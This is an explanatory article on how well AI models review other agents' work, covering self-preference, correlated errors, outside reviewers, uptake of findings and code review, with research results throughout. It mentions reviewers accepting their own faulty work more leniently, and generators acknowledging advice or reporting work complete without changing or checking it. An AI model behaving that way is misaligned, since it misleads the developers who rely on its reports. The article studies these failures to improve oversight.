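Self-preference can noticeably change a score when criteria call for judgment. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about four points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly eleven. The Llama models showed no self-preference. Pombal and colleagues had no true scores for this test, so they used a majority vote of five models instead. Self-preference was more likely on criteria that penalise a fault than on criteria that reward a merit. In a separate test with criteria that code could check, a panel of five graders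 from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Changing the reviewer also changes how strict the review is, which can matter more than self-preference. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), research agents reviewed 117 agent-written papers. Every author agent got its lowest scores from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code, and the two reviewers' average scores differed by 2.8 points. A developer who switches to a stricter reviewer and keeps the old pass mark may see rejections jump even though the work is no worse.

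#### Correlated errors

An outside reviewer can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one, and models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers.

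Choosing a reviewer model from a different developer reduces shared errors only modestly. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. On a larger leaderboard, the difference was about seven points. Accuracy had a stronger effect. Pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

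Studies of different tasks have found that models tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between models' errors in rough numerical estimates, and no clear sign that errors were more alike within a model family than across families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine graders provided about as much information as 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors had been independent.

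*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides a good argument against letting models vote. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always pick the right answer. A reviewer that reports faults is more useful than a voter because it can name a specific problem for the generator to check. With several reviewers, it therefore makes sense to pool and test all their findings, including those that only one reviewer reported.

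#### Do outside reviewers do better?

Despite these shared errors, outside reviewers do have an advantage in the largest comparison, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). Open models solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged one another's solutions as correct or incorrect. The gain from verification was measured as the share of accepted solutions that were correct minus the share of all solutions that were correct. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted solutions are right, the gain is 15 points. This is the improvement to expect if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution.

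The gain from verification was smallest when a model judged its own solutions, larger when it judged those of another model in its family, and generally largest across families. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong solutions it accepted. The verifier worked from the problem and the solution, so leaving out the earlier conversation evidently doesn't remove this bias.

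Lu and colleagues also found that strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Signs of self-checking already appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1% to 2% for older model families, so there were few errors left for another check to catch. Verification helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. For factual work, access to sources may therefore matter more than the choice of model.

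These were short problems, and the verifier only had to accept or reject. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers that had to find the errors. Its 900 review sessions, under ten conditions, include the 360 same-model sessions from the earlier study, on the same 30 pieces of work, so the two studies aren't independent. The new reviewers were GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before the analysis, Song audited all the records and excluded the self-review run of uncertain origin and 14 outside reviews that failed.

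GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32%, not significantly different from the 28.6% for the generator's own model in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash offered no advantage, scoring 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it. Pairing GPT-5.4 with the generator's own model had a clearer benefit. One new-session review and one GPT-5.4 review together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two new-session reviews matched 64 (42.7%).

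The mixed pair may have matched more errors because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the two reviewers differed. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 52% of the errors and the mixed pair matched 57%, a gap that chance could explain. The 56.7% is also the best result from several possible pairings. Across the runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of new-session reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%. When Song repeated the comparison on another benchmark's published data, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

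The best reviewer may also depend on the kind of work. On code, the generator's own model in a new session had the highest F1 (40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4). On tutorials, every outside condition beat every same-model condition, and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% against 24.5%. Song didn't test these differences for significance. Gaps in the outside models' knowledge caused about 9% of their false findings, most often a claim that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

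#### When the outside model is weaker

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and had to return either the draft or its own corrected version as the final program. Hidden tests decided whether that program was right. Alone, Claude solved 91.4% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%.

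| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Solved after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts overall when it reviewed them, but it made Claude's worse. In one case GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for computing running medians with one that failed. The earlier formula for $G$ explains much of the loss. When review repairs 30% of faulty drafts and damages 12% of correct ones, it helps only if more than about 29% of the drafts are faulty, and fewer than 9% of Claude's were. The cheapest good arrangement here was Claude with no reviewer, at $0.23 per problem. GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer cost $0.44 per problem and solved slightly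 fewer.

Kim and colleagues' data suggest why a weaker reviewer has this trouble. They had one model judge others by treating the judge's own answers as correct. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. It overrated weaker models that shared its mistakes.

But a weaker reviewer isn't always harmful. Zhang and colleagues' cheap reviewer improved the work of larger models, but it could run the work and left the changes to the generator. Xiang and colleagues' reviewer couldn't run the work and made the changes itself, and they suggest that a reviewer should first decide whether to intervene. Their experiment used only two models, so it can't separate the effect of strength from other differences between them, and both developers have since released newer models. It is probably still risky with other models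 to let a weaker reviewer rewrite work that is usually right when it can only read that work.

### What to show the reviewer

**The original request.** In Song's first study, the new-session reviewer did worse with the original request than without it (23.8% against 28.6%), though the difference narrowly missed significance. In the second, withholding the request raised F1 by two or three points for the Gemini models and made no difference for GPT-5.4. Song argues that a reviewer with a list of requirements checks the work against the list and overlooks other faults. That may be right, but the experiments favor the reviewer that sees less, because they used finished work with planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, many of which are visible in the work itself. A generator can also produce flawless work that nobody asked for, and a reviewer without the request can't notice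 this. For most agent work, the reviewer should see the request. If a mistake would be serious, a second reviewer could check the work without it.

A reviewer of code often gets only the changed lines. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent caught 71.9% of known bugs within its first five findings. The same agents did as much as 25.5% worse on a company's internal code, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changes. Finding them took knowledge of the domain, reading more of the code, or running the program. Switching models can't make up for missing information like this. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), none of ten models separated wrong from correct implementations well with the information they had.

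**The generator's claims.** A statement such as "all tests pass" can mislead a reviewer that accepts it, but it also gives the reviewer something definite to test. Zhang and colleagues tried reviewers that collected the agent's claims and set out to disprove them, but the experiment was too small to show whether these did better than reviewers that worked from the task alone. Song mentions a pilot in which the later stages of a review pipeline could see the earlier stages' conclusions and only confirmed them. This is weak evidence, but it is easy to have the reviewer write down its own findings before it reads anyone else's.

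Showing the reviewer the agent's trajectory brings back much of the context that a new session removes, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it didn't seem worth the extra cost. The reviewer still needs the trajectory to check how the agent worked, for instance whether it opened the sources it cites.

### Which separation to choose

| Choice | What it buys | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new session | Less inflated ratings of faulty work; no proven gain in errors found over a single self-review | The default for a second look, and the safer choice when the generator is the strongest model available |
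| Outside model of equal or greater strength | Some errors the generator's model misses; fewer wrong answers accepted | The generator often fails, or the work is mainly prose and facts |
| One review of each kind | More errors found than with two same-model reviews (56.7% against 42.7% in Song's best pairing) | A missed error costs much more than a false alarm |
| Weaker outside model | A low price, and useful findings if it can run the work | Only if it reports faults and leaves the changes to the generator. It is worse than the same model in a new session when the generator is usually right and the reviewer rewrites the work from reading alone |
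| Request and surroundings shown | Faults that the work alone doesn't reveal | Nearly always |
| Generator's claims shown | Definite statements to test | After the reviewer has recorded its own findings |
| Trajectory shown | Evidence of how the agent worked | When the process itself needs checking |

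## Turning findings into better work

A reviewer can catch more errors without making the work better. For a finding to improve the result, it has to be right, the generator has to act on it, and the revision has to succeed. A wrong finding can do harm if the generator acts on it.

### The same solutions, three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, traced every rejection to its outcome. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers each checked all 100 solutions: the generator's own model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that could solve almost none of the problems. Since they all checked the same solutions, luck in the generator's first attempt can't explain any difference between the reviewers.

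Each reviewer saw the problem and the last 2,000 characters of the solution, but not the correct answer. The reviewer accepted or rejected the solution and wrote a critique. After a rejection, the generator revised its solution once. Every answer was a number, so a program could grade it by exact match.

| | Generator's own model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers rejected (of 48)** | 41 | 27 | 2 |
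| Repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| **Right answers rejected (of 52)** | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| **Final accuracy** | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review had the highest recall, 85% against 56% for gpt-oss-20b, but it gained half as much. Only repairs and damage change the number of right answers:

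$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\text{repairs} - \text{damages}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

For self-review this is (9 − 3)/100, or 6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.146). For gpt-oss-20b it is (12 − 0)/100, or 12 points, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005). The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.238), so the experiment doesn't establish that gpt-oss-20b leads to better final answers than self-review. It does establish that self-review rejects far more right answers, with 17 that only self-review rejected and none that only gpt-oss-20b rejected.

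The share of wrong answers that end up repaired is the product of three rates: recall, uptake (how often the generator changes its answer after a correct rejection), and how often the changed answer is right. For self-review and gpt-oss-20b respectively, these are

$$\frac{41}{48}\times\frac{32}{41}\times\frac{9}{32}=\frac{9}{48}\approx 19\%, \qquad \frac{27}{48}\times\frac{24}{27}\times\frac{12}{24}=\frac{12}{48}=25\%.$$

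Self-review lost its lead mostly at the last step, where 28% of the changed answers were right, against 50% for gpt-oss-20b. Its critiques may have been no worse, since some of the extra errors it caught may have been on problems that the generator couldn't solve with any critique. The difference is also small enough to be chance.

#### What the false rejections could have cost

The generator changed its answer after only 3 of self-review's 18 false rejections. All three changed answers were necessarily wrong, because each problem has a single right number. If the generator had changed its answer all 18 times, accuracy would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%, below the 52% it reached without review. If it had also fixed the nine wrong answers it left unchanged, accuracy would only have returned to 52%.

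So the damage count was low because of the generator, and a developer who looked only at damage would have thought the reviewer much safer than it was. The generator changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that self-review rejected, so Tanveer's explanation, "revision inertia", doesn't seem quite right. The generator may have been good at telling sound critiques from unsound ones, or it may have solved each problem again and got the same answer wherever it knew the method. The experiment never gave the generator a bare rejection like the one in Zhang and colleagues' rejection gate, so nobody knows how much the critiques contributed.

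Some of the wrong critiques were persuasive. On one problem, the right answer was 17 circles, but the generator changed its answer to 7 after the reviewer objected that some of the circles must coincide and cited a well-known theorem about triangles. The weakest reviewer instead praised a wrong solution, which gave 6 when the answer was 133. Over the whole experiment, it doubled token use without changing any answers.

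Tanveer's study is a pilot with one generator, one benchmark and one round of revision. A rate limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. As he notes, this can only have lowered the reviewer's measured recall, but it could also have hidden some false rejections.

### Revisions that fail

Failed revisions are also common in other experiments. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) had models review their own answers or debate copies of themselves on four mathematics and science benchmarks. When models changed their answers, between 53% and 94% of the new answers were wrong in each of the 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method analysed. Counted the same way, 74% of the new answers in Tanveer's self-review were wrong, as were 50% of those after review by gpt-oss-20b. The comparison is loose because Nilayam and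 colleagues treated any change of answer as a detected error and did not use a separate reviewer.

These figures sound worse than they are, since replacing one wrong answer with another costs nothing in accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues argue that extra agents or rounds can't improve expected accuracy while most changed answers are wrong, but this doesn't follow. A model that changes ten wrong answers and gets two of them right has failed 80% of the time and is still two answers better off. In their own data, debate raised GPT-4.1 from 36.7% to 45.2% on competition problems, although 84% of its changed answers were wrong. (They think majority voting among the copies explains much of that gain.)

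GPT-4.1's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell two points when it reviewed its own answers, so it must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. That is hard to reconcile with Nilayam and colleagues' statement that fewer than 2% of all changes started from a right answer.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between doubting an answer and fixing it. On a test with objective answers, five models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, yet their accuracy barely changed. The models could tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent, but they didn't reliably find better ones. Tyen and colleagues got a better result when they told models where the mistake was, which suggests that a reviewer should do more than flag an answer as doubtful.

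### Findings that go unused

A correct finding is also wasted if the generator doesn't revise its work. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared two ways for copies of gpt-oss-120b to work together on 4,181 olympiad problems. In the pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, a generator answered it, and a reviewer approved the answer or sent it back with advice. In the group discussion, three equal copies worked on a shared draft and could submit it only after all three approved it.

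| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's warnings that were right (precision) | 86% | 64% |
| Useful findings after which the answer changed | 34% | 94% |
| Right answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| First submission correct | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Tokens per problem | 400,000 | 616,000 |

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer but solved fewer problems. In one case, its reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. This tendency to keep the original answer also protected correct answers when the reviewer wrongly flagged them. A developer who makes the pipeline act on more findings should therefore expect it to spoil more correct answers, unless the findings are also precise.

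The difference in accuracy can't be attributed to uptake alone, because the two designs also differ in who sees the draft and who must approve it. The rules of the group discussion also make changes more likely, whatever the critique contains. When Yang and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the study with Google's Gemma 3 models, the gap in uptake was even larger (9% against 74%), but the overall ranking of the designs changed.

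They also tried to raise uptake within the pipeline. Requiring the generator to acknowledge the reviewer's advice in words lowered uptake from 34% to 18% and correct first submissions from 72.8% to 71.0%. The generator could meet this requirement by acknowledging the advice and keeping its answer. Putting the advice directly into the generator's working context raised correct first submissions to 74.5%. Uptake in that version was only 23%, compared with 34% in the original pipeline, so the improvement probably didn't come from the generator acting on more findings.

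Developers should measure how much of a review an agent acted on by comparing the work before and after the review, because the agent's claim to have addressed every comment is not evidence that it changed anything.

### Precision and recall in code review

Code review is where developers have the most experience choosing between catching more bugs and raising fewer false alarms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to criticise code ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code to provide known faults to find, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than contractors who reviewed the code themselves.

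The more claims a critique contained, the likelier it was to include the real bug, but also to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues built an adjustable setting for this. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$R + \lambda n,$$

where $R$ is a predicted quality rating from a model trained on human judgments, $n$ is the number of passages that the critique objects to, and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts. A higher $\lambda$ gives longer critiques, with more real faults and more spurious ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best in practice. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones made fewer false claims than the model alone.

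#### OpenAI's reviewer

When OpenAI deployed a code reviewer for daily use, it gave up some recall in exchange for precision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that engineers bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy, however many bugs it could catch. They want each finding to have a positive expected benefit. If $P$ is the probability that the finding is right, $S$ the cost it saves if so, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the further cost of a false alarm, the condition is

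$$P S - V - (1-P)F > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad P > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose that checking a finding takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A finding that would save an hour is then worth reporting if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A finding that would save two minutes is not worth reporting even if it is certainly right, so correct comments about style can make a review worse.

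In OpenAI's tests, a reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

Overall, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for changes written by people. These figures measure uptake rather than precision, because an engineer can ignore a correct comment or make an unnecessary change.

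Trębacz and colleagues use different priorities for the automatic checks that help train code-writing models, where they try to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate false alarms. A reviewer inside an agent's loop falls somewhere between the two. It can report more than it would to a busy engineer, because an agent doesn't lose patience and can often test a doubtful finding with little effort. But if the agent can't test the findings, each false alarm puts correct work at risk.

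#### Anthropic's reviewer

Anthropic's review service checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves before engineers see it. Anthropic reports that the share of code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the service. Engineers rarely mark its findings as incorrect, but the announcement has no figure for how many comments led to a change, so a comparison with OpenAI's 52.7% isn't possible.

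A reviewer with high precision can still miss many problems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a retrospective analysis found that Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the checks used at the time, so they were probably harder to spot than most.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that when a code change causes an incident, the team works out how the automated reviewer could have caught it and adds the change to a permanent test set. After more than six months of building up trust, automated review has replaced human review for some less critical parts of the product. Code owners still read every change to the core.

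### Writing findings the generator can use

"The discount logic looks fragile" is a poor finding even if it's true. The generator has to guess what is wrong, and it may rewrite code that works. A more useful version, for an invented billing program, would be:

> `invoice.py`, line 212, subtracts the fixed discount after adding tax. Section 3 of the specification requires the discount to come first. A test case is a €100 item with a €10 discount and 20% tax, which should cost €108. The program charges €110.

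The location saves the generator from searching for the fault. The generator can also compare the stated requirement with the specification and reject the finding if they differ. The failing test is the most valuable part because the generator can run it before changing anything, to see whether the fault is real, and again afterwards, to see whether it is gone. In the COBOL case from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, before changing the program, the agent reproduced the one-byte difference that the reviewer had reported.

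The documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review* service suggests that reviewers report only findings they can support with evidence. One of its sample rules requires any claim about the code's behaviour to cite a file and line, so that the reviewer doesn't infer what a function does from its name. In factual writing, the equivalent is to quote the doubtful sentence next to the passage in the source that contradicts it. In mathematics, it is to give a counterexample or a recalculation. A reviewer held to that standard would have had to show which of the 17 circles coincided, which it could not have done.

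It also helps to separate the fault from the proposed fix, since a reviewer can be right about one and wrong about the other. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to give a reason for the score and then a specific edit, such as inserting a missing step before the conclusion. The resulting revisions improved 73% of answers, and 93% were no worse than before. But GPT-5 judged the improvement on the same criterion that had guided the revision, so some answers may have become worse in other ways.

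The generator should be free to reject a finding it can't reproduce, as long as it gives its reasons. When Claude fixes findings from a review in the desktop app, Anthropic's software marks each one as fixed, skipped or needing no change. A developer can compare a list like this with the actual changes to measure how many findings led to changes, and can check the skipped findings for false alarms.

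### When to stop revising

A reviewer that helps in the first round can do harm in a later one. Tanveer's self-review fixed 9 of 48 wrong answers and spoiled 3 of 52 right ones. At those rates, another round would help only if more than about 24% of the answers were still wrong. The real threshold is probably higher, because the remaining errors are ones the generator has already failed to fix.

The simplest stopping rule is to end the loop when the reviewer has no serious finding it can demonstrate. Minor findings shouldn't keep the loop going, because a reviewer can nearly always think of another one. Anthropic suggests telling the reviewer to report only important problems after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach a seventh round over style. A higher score from the same grader isn't a good enough reason to continue either, since scores can rise without the work improving.

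If two attempts at repair fail to resolve a serious finding, a third with the same generator and finding is unlikely to go better, so it makes more sense to pass the problem to a person or a stronger model. The harness should also save every version and rerun the earlier tests after each revision. If a revision breaks something that used to work and the generator can't quickly fix it, the developer can go back to the previous version and deal with the remaining fault separately.

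## Errors that a separate reviewer still misses

Even a separate reviewer with good instructions approves a lot of faulty work. Most of these misses have one of four causes, and a developer can look for signs of each.

| Why the reviewer misses the fault | Telltale sign |
|---|---|
| It shares the generator's wrong assumption, or has no way to check it | It gives a right and a wrong version of the same work the same verdict |
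| It can't perceive or judge the quality in question | Its score hardly moves when someone deliberately ruins that quality |
| It is lenient toward work that looks plausible | It mentions the fault in its notes and approves anyway, or its wrong approvals far outnumber its false rejections |
| It never ran or read the part with the fault | The log of its session contains no command, click or page view for that part |

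### Assumptions the reviewer shares or cannot check

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon studied what happens when later work builds on a coding agent's unnoticed mistake. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent worked through each chain in order, starting a new conversation for every request but building on the code it had produced so far. After each request, hidden tests from the project's developers checked the code, but the agent never learned the result.

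An agent builds on a broken assumption when it treats earlier work as correct although it contains an unnoticed mistake. One chain of requests came from cleo, a library for command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are markers a programmer writes above a function to change how the program treats it. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone, and GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9 asked for all three to work together on one function and didn't mention a decorator used alone. In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 saw that the decorators came from the latest commit and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them so that those two no longer registered the function when used alone.

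The code passed all 41 application tests that GPT-5.6 could see, and GPT-5.6 reported the work complete. But two hidden tests from request 8 now failed and kept failing for the other eleven requests in the chain. Each of those requests started from code that GPT-5.6 wrongly treated as correct.

On average, the ten models completed 51% of the chains of requests, although they completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests. Unnoticed mistakes explain part of the gap. Three models failed 22% to 29% of the requests that came right after an unnoticed mistake, but 6% to 14% of the same requests when they started from the developers' correct code. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%).

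#### Ten reviewers, 2,180 implementations

To test whether a second model would catch such mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model, for a total of 2,180 implementations. Every model then reviewed all of them without knowing which model had written each one. The reviewers worked in fresh containers, where they could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

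The results use Youden's J, which is recall $r$ minus the false rejection rate $f$:

$$J = r - f$$

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer that rejects 60% of implementations at random will reject 60% of the wrong ones and 60% of the correct ones, so its J is 0. The same is true for any other percentage, so a reviewer can't raise its J just by being stricter.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones accepted | Correct ones rejected | J | Pairs told apart |
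|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

Seven of the ten reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all GPT models, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Reviewers both rejected the wrong implementation and accepted the correct one in only 4% to 19% of the pairs.

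The best J, 0.15, is still close to guessing. When half the implementations are wrong, a reviewer's accuracy is $(1+J)/2$, so Opus 5.5 was right about 57.5% of the time and a coin would be right 50% of the time. A low J also makes it hard to estimate how much of an agent's work is faulty. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges for agents that carry out transactions, recommends correcting for a judge's errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the reviewer rejects a share $a$ of the work, the faulty share is

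$$p = \frac{a-f}{r-f} = \frac{a-f}{J}.$$

With Opus 5.5's rates, a rejection rate of 10% implies that about 14% of the work is faulty, and a rejection rate of 12% implies about 28%. The estimate is useless when J is 0.01.

GPT-6 Astra correctly told apart only 8.6% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, because it gave both members of a pair the same verdict about 84% of the time. Its verdicts evidently depended much more on the request than on the code. It may have settled on one reading of the request and judged both implementations by it.

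Reviewers were also more lenient with their own mistakes. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Review by a different model was stricter but not much more accurate, because the models also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct work, compared with 14% to 34% of their own. Different models tended to fail at the same points, as research on correlated errors would predict. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent.

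Some of the wrong implementations may have been marked wrong only because the hidden tests were unfair. When Cuadron and Gupta had models examine 4,787 failed requests, the models attributed 795 of the failures, or about 17%, to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. No reviewer could be expected to catch those. But even if 17% of the wrong implementations in the review experiment were like this, Opus 5.5 would have caught at most 28% of the rest.

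#### Is new evidence what makes review work?

These results are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a cheap reviewer raised the share of Terminal-Bench coding tasks solved by about six to ten points. One possible explanation is that review works when the reviewer can gather evidence the generator lacked, by running the work or consulting the requirement, and fails when both rely on the same misleading information.

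The two worked examples fit this well. In the COBOL task, the original program was available, so the reviewer could run it on a new input to see the right output. In the cleo chain, a reviewer that knew only request 9 would have had little reason to try a decorator on its own. If it had tried one, it could not have worked out from that request what should happen.

*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5 reviewed and revised its own patches for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It followed written checking procedures but was told not to run tests. It fixed 8 of 93 wrong patches and broke 2 of 407 correct ones, a net gain of 1.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers, which could run the work, produced gains of four to seven points on tasks from the same benchmark. But those reviewers were also a separate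 model, and the agents they checked had more room for improvement.

The BOBA reviewers did run the code, so a failure to run it does not fully explain why reviewers miss errors. In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer's own tests ran and exercised the implementation, but this made almost no difference to the verdicts. At best, 12.8% of a reviewer's test suites failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one. Running the work seems to help only if the reviewer can also reliably tell what the right result is, for example from a reference program or a clear requirement. Many reviewers probably could not. When four models wrote tests from the request alone, only 30% to 56% of their test suites passed the developers' own correct code.

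Cuadron and Gupta's experiments with an outside check provide the best evidence that information matters. When an agent failed a request, they told it that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code, which raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. In a related test, a fresh start without the message didn't help. More specific messages helped more. Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its misses after the bare message and 44.5% when the message named the failing tests. But these messages came from the hidden tests and were always true. When the researchers added false alarms on half of the correct submissions, most of the gain disappeared, so a reviewer as strict as GPT-6 Astra would be a poor substitute for those tests.

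The papers fit the explanation but don't establish it. Zhang and colleagues counted tasks solved after a revision, and even a rejection with no information raised that number, whereas the BOBA reviewers only gave verdicts. Agents had also already submitted the wrong implementations in BOBA as finished, usually after testing them, so the easy mistakes were gone. A proper test would keep the tasks and models fixed and vary only what the reviewer could run and read. OpenAI's comparison of reviewers with and without access to the whole codebase comes closest, but it changed both what they could read and what they could run.

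### Errors planted in research papers

Reviewers do better at catching an error when the work itself contains evidence of it. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 74 research papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. One language model wrote the errors, and another kept only those that contradicted something else in the paper or were plainly unsound. A reviewer got credit if it quoted the altered passage and explained the error.

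The table gives recall on the 24 papers that the strongest models reviewed. OpenAIReview is an open-source system that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. Reviewer3 is a commercial service.

| Type of error | Example | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Calling a p-value of 0.20 strong evidence against the null hypothesis | 67.0% | 85.2% | 35.4% |
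| False claim | Stating that a higher mean squared error means better predictions | 67.0% | 83.3% | 28.1% |
| Reasoning | Proving a result for positive numbers and concluding that it holds for all | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Surface | Changing a plus to a minus, or a sample of 100 to 10 | 45.8% | 47.3% | 18.8% |
| All types | | 59.8% | 71.6% | 26.5% |

GPT-5.5 had the most trouble catching the smallest changes. A formula with the wrong sign looks as plausible as the right one, so the reviewer has to work it out again or compare it with another passage. OpenAIReview's running summary helped a lot with false claims and bad experiments but hardly at all with surface errors. But Nguyen and colleagues ran the models without their reasoning mode, and a model that reasons at length might do better on the algebra. Reviewer3's recall is low partly because it is designed to make only a handful of high-priority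 comments per paper.

The six models that Nguyen and colleagues tried in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors, a useful gain over the best single model, but none of them found the other 16.7%. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, which would also add up across six reviewers. In a public version of OpenAIReview, about 39% of the comments that users voted down were false positives.

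Real mistakes may be harder to find than these invented ones. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model inventing errors may favour ones that other models notice easily. They also kept only errors with visible evidence against them, which excluded mistakes that a reviewer could discover only by repeating the experiment or looking at the data.

### Qualities the reviewer cannot perceive

Anthropic's evaluator couldn't hear the music program it was testing. Even a reviewer that can read all of the work can't judge some qualities from the text alone. For instance, to decide whether a research idea is new, it has to know what others have already published.

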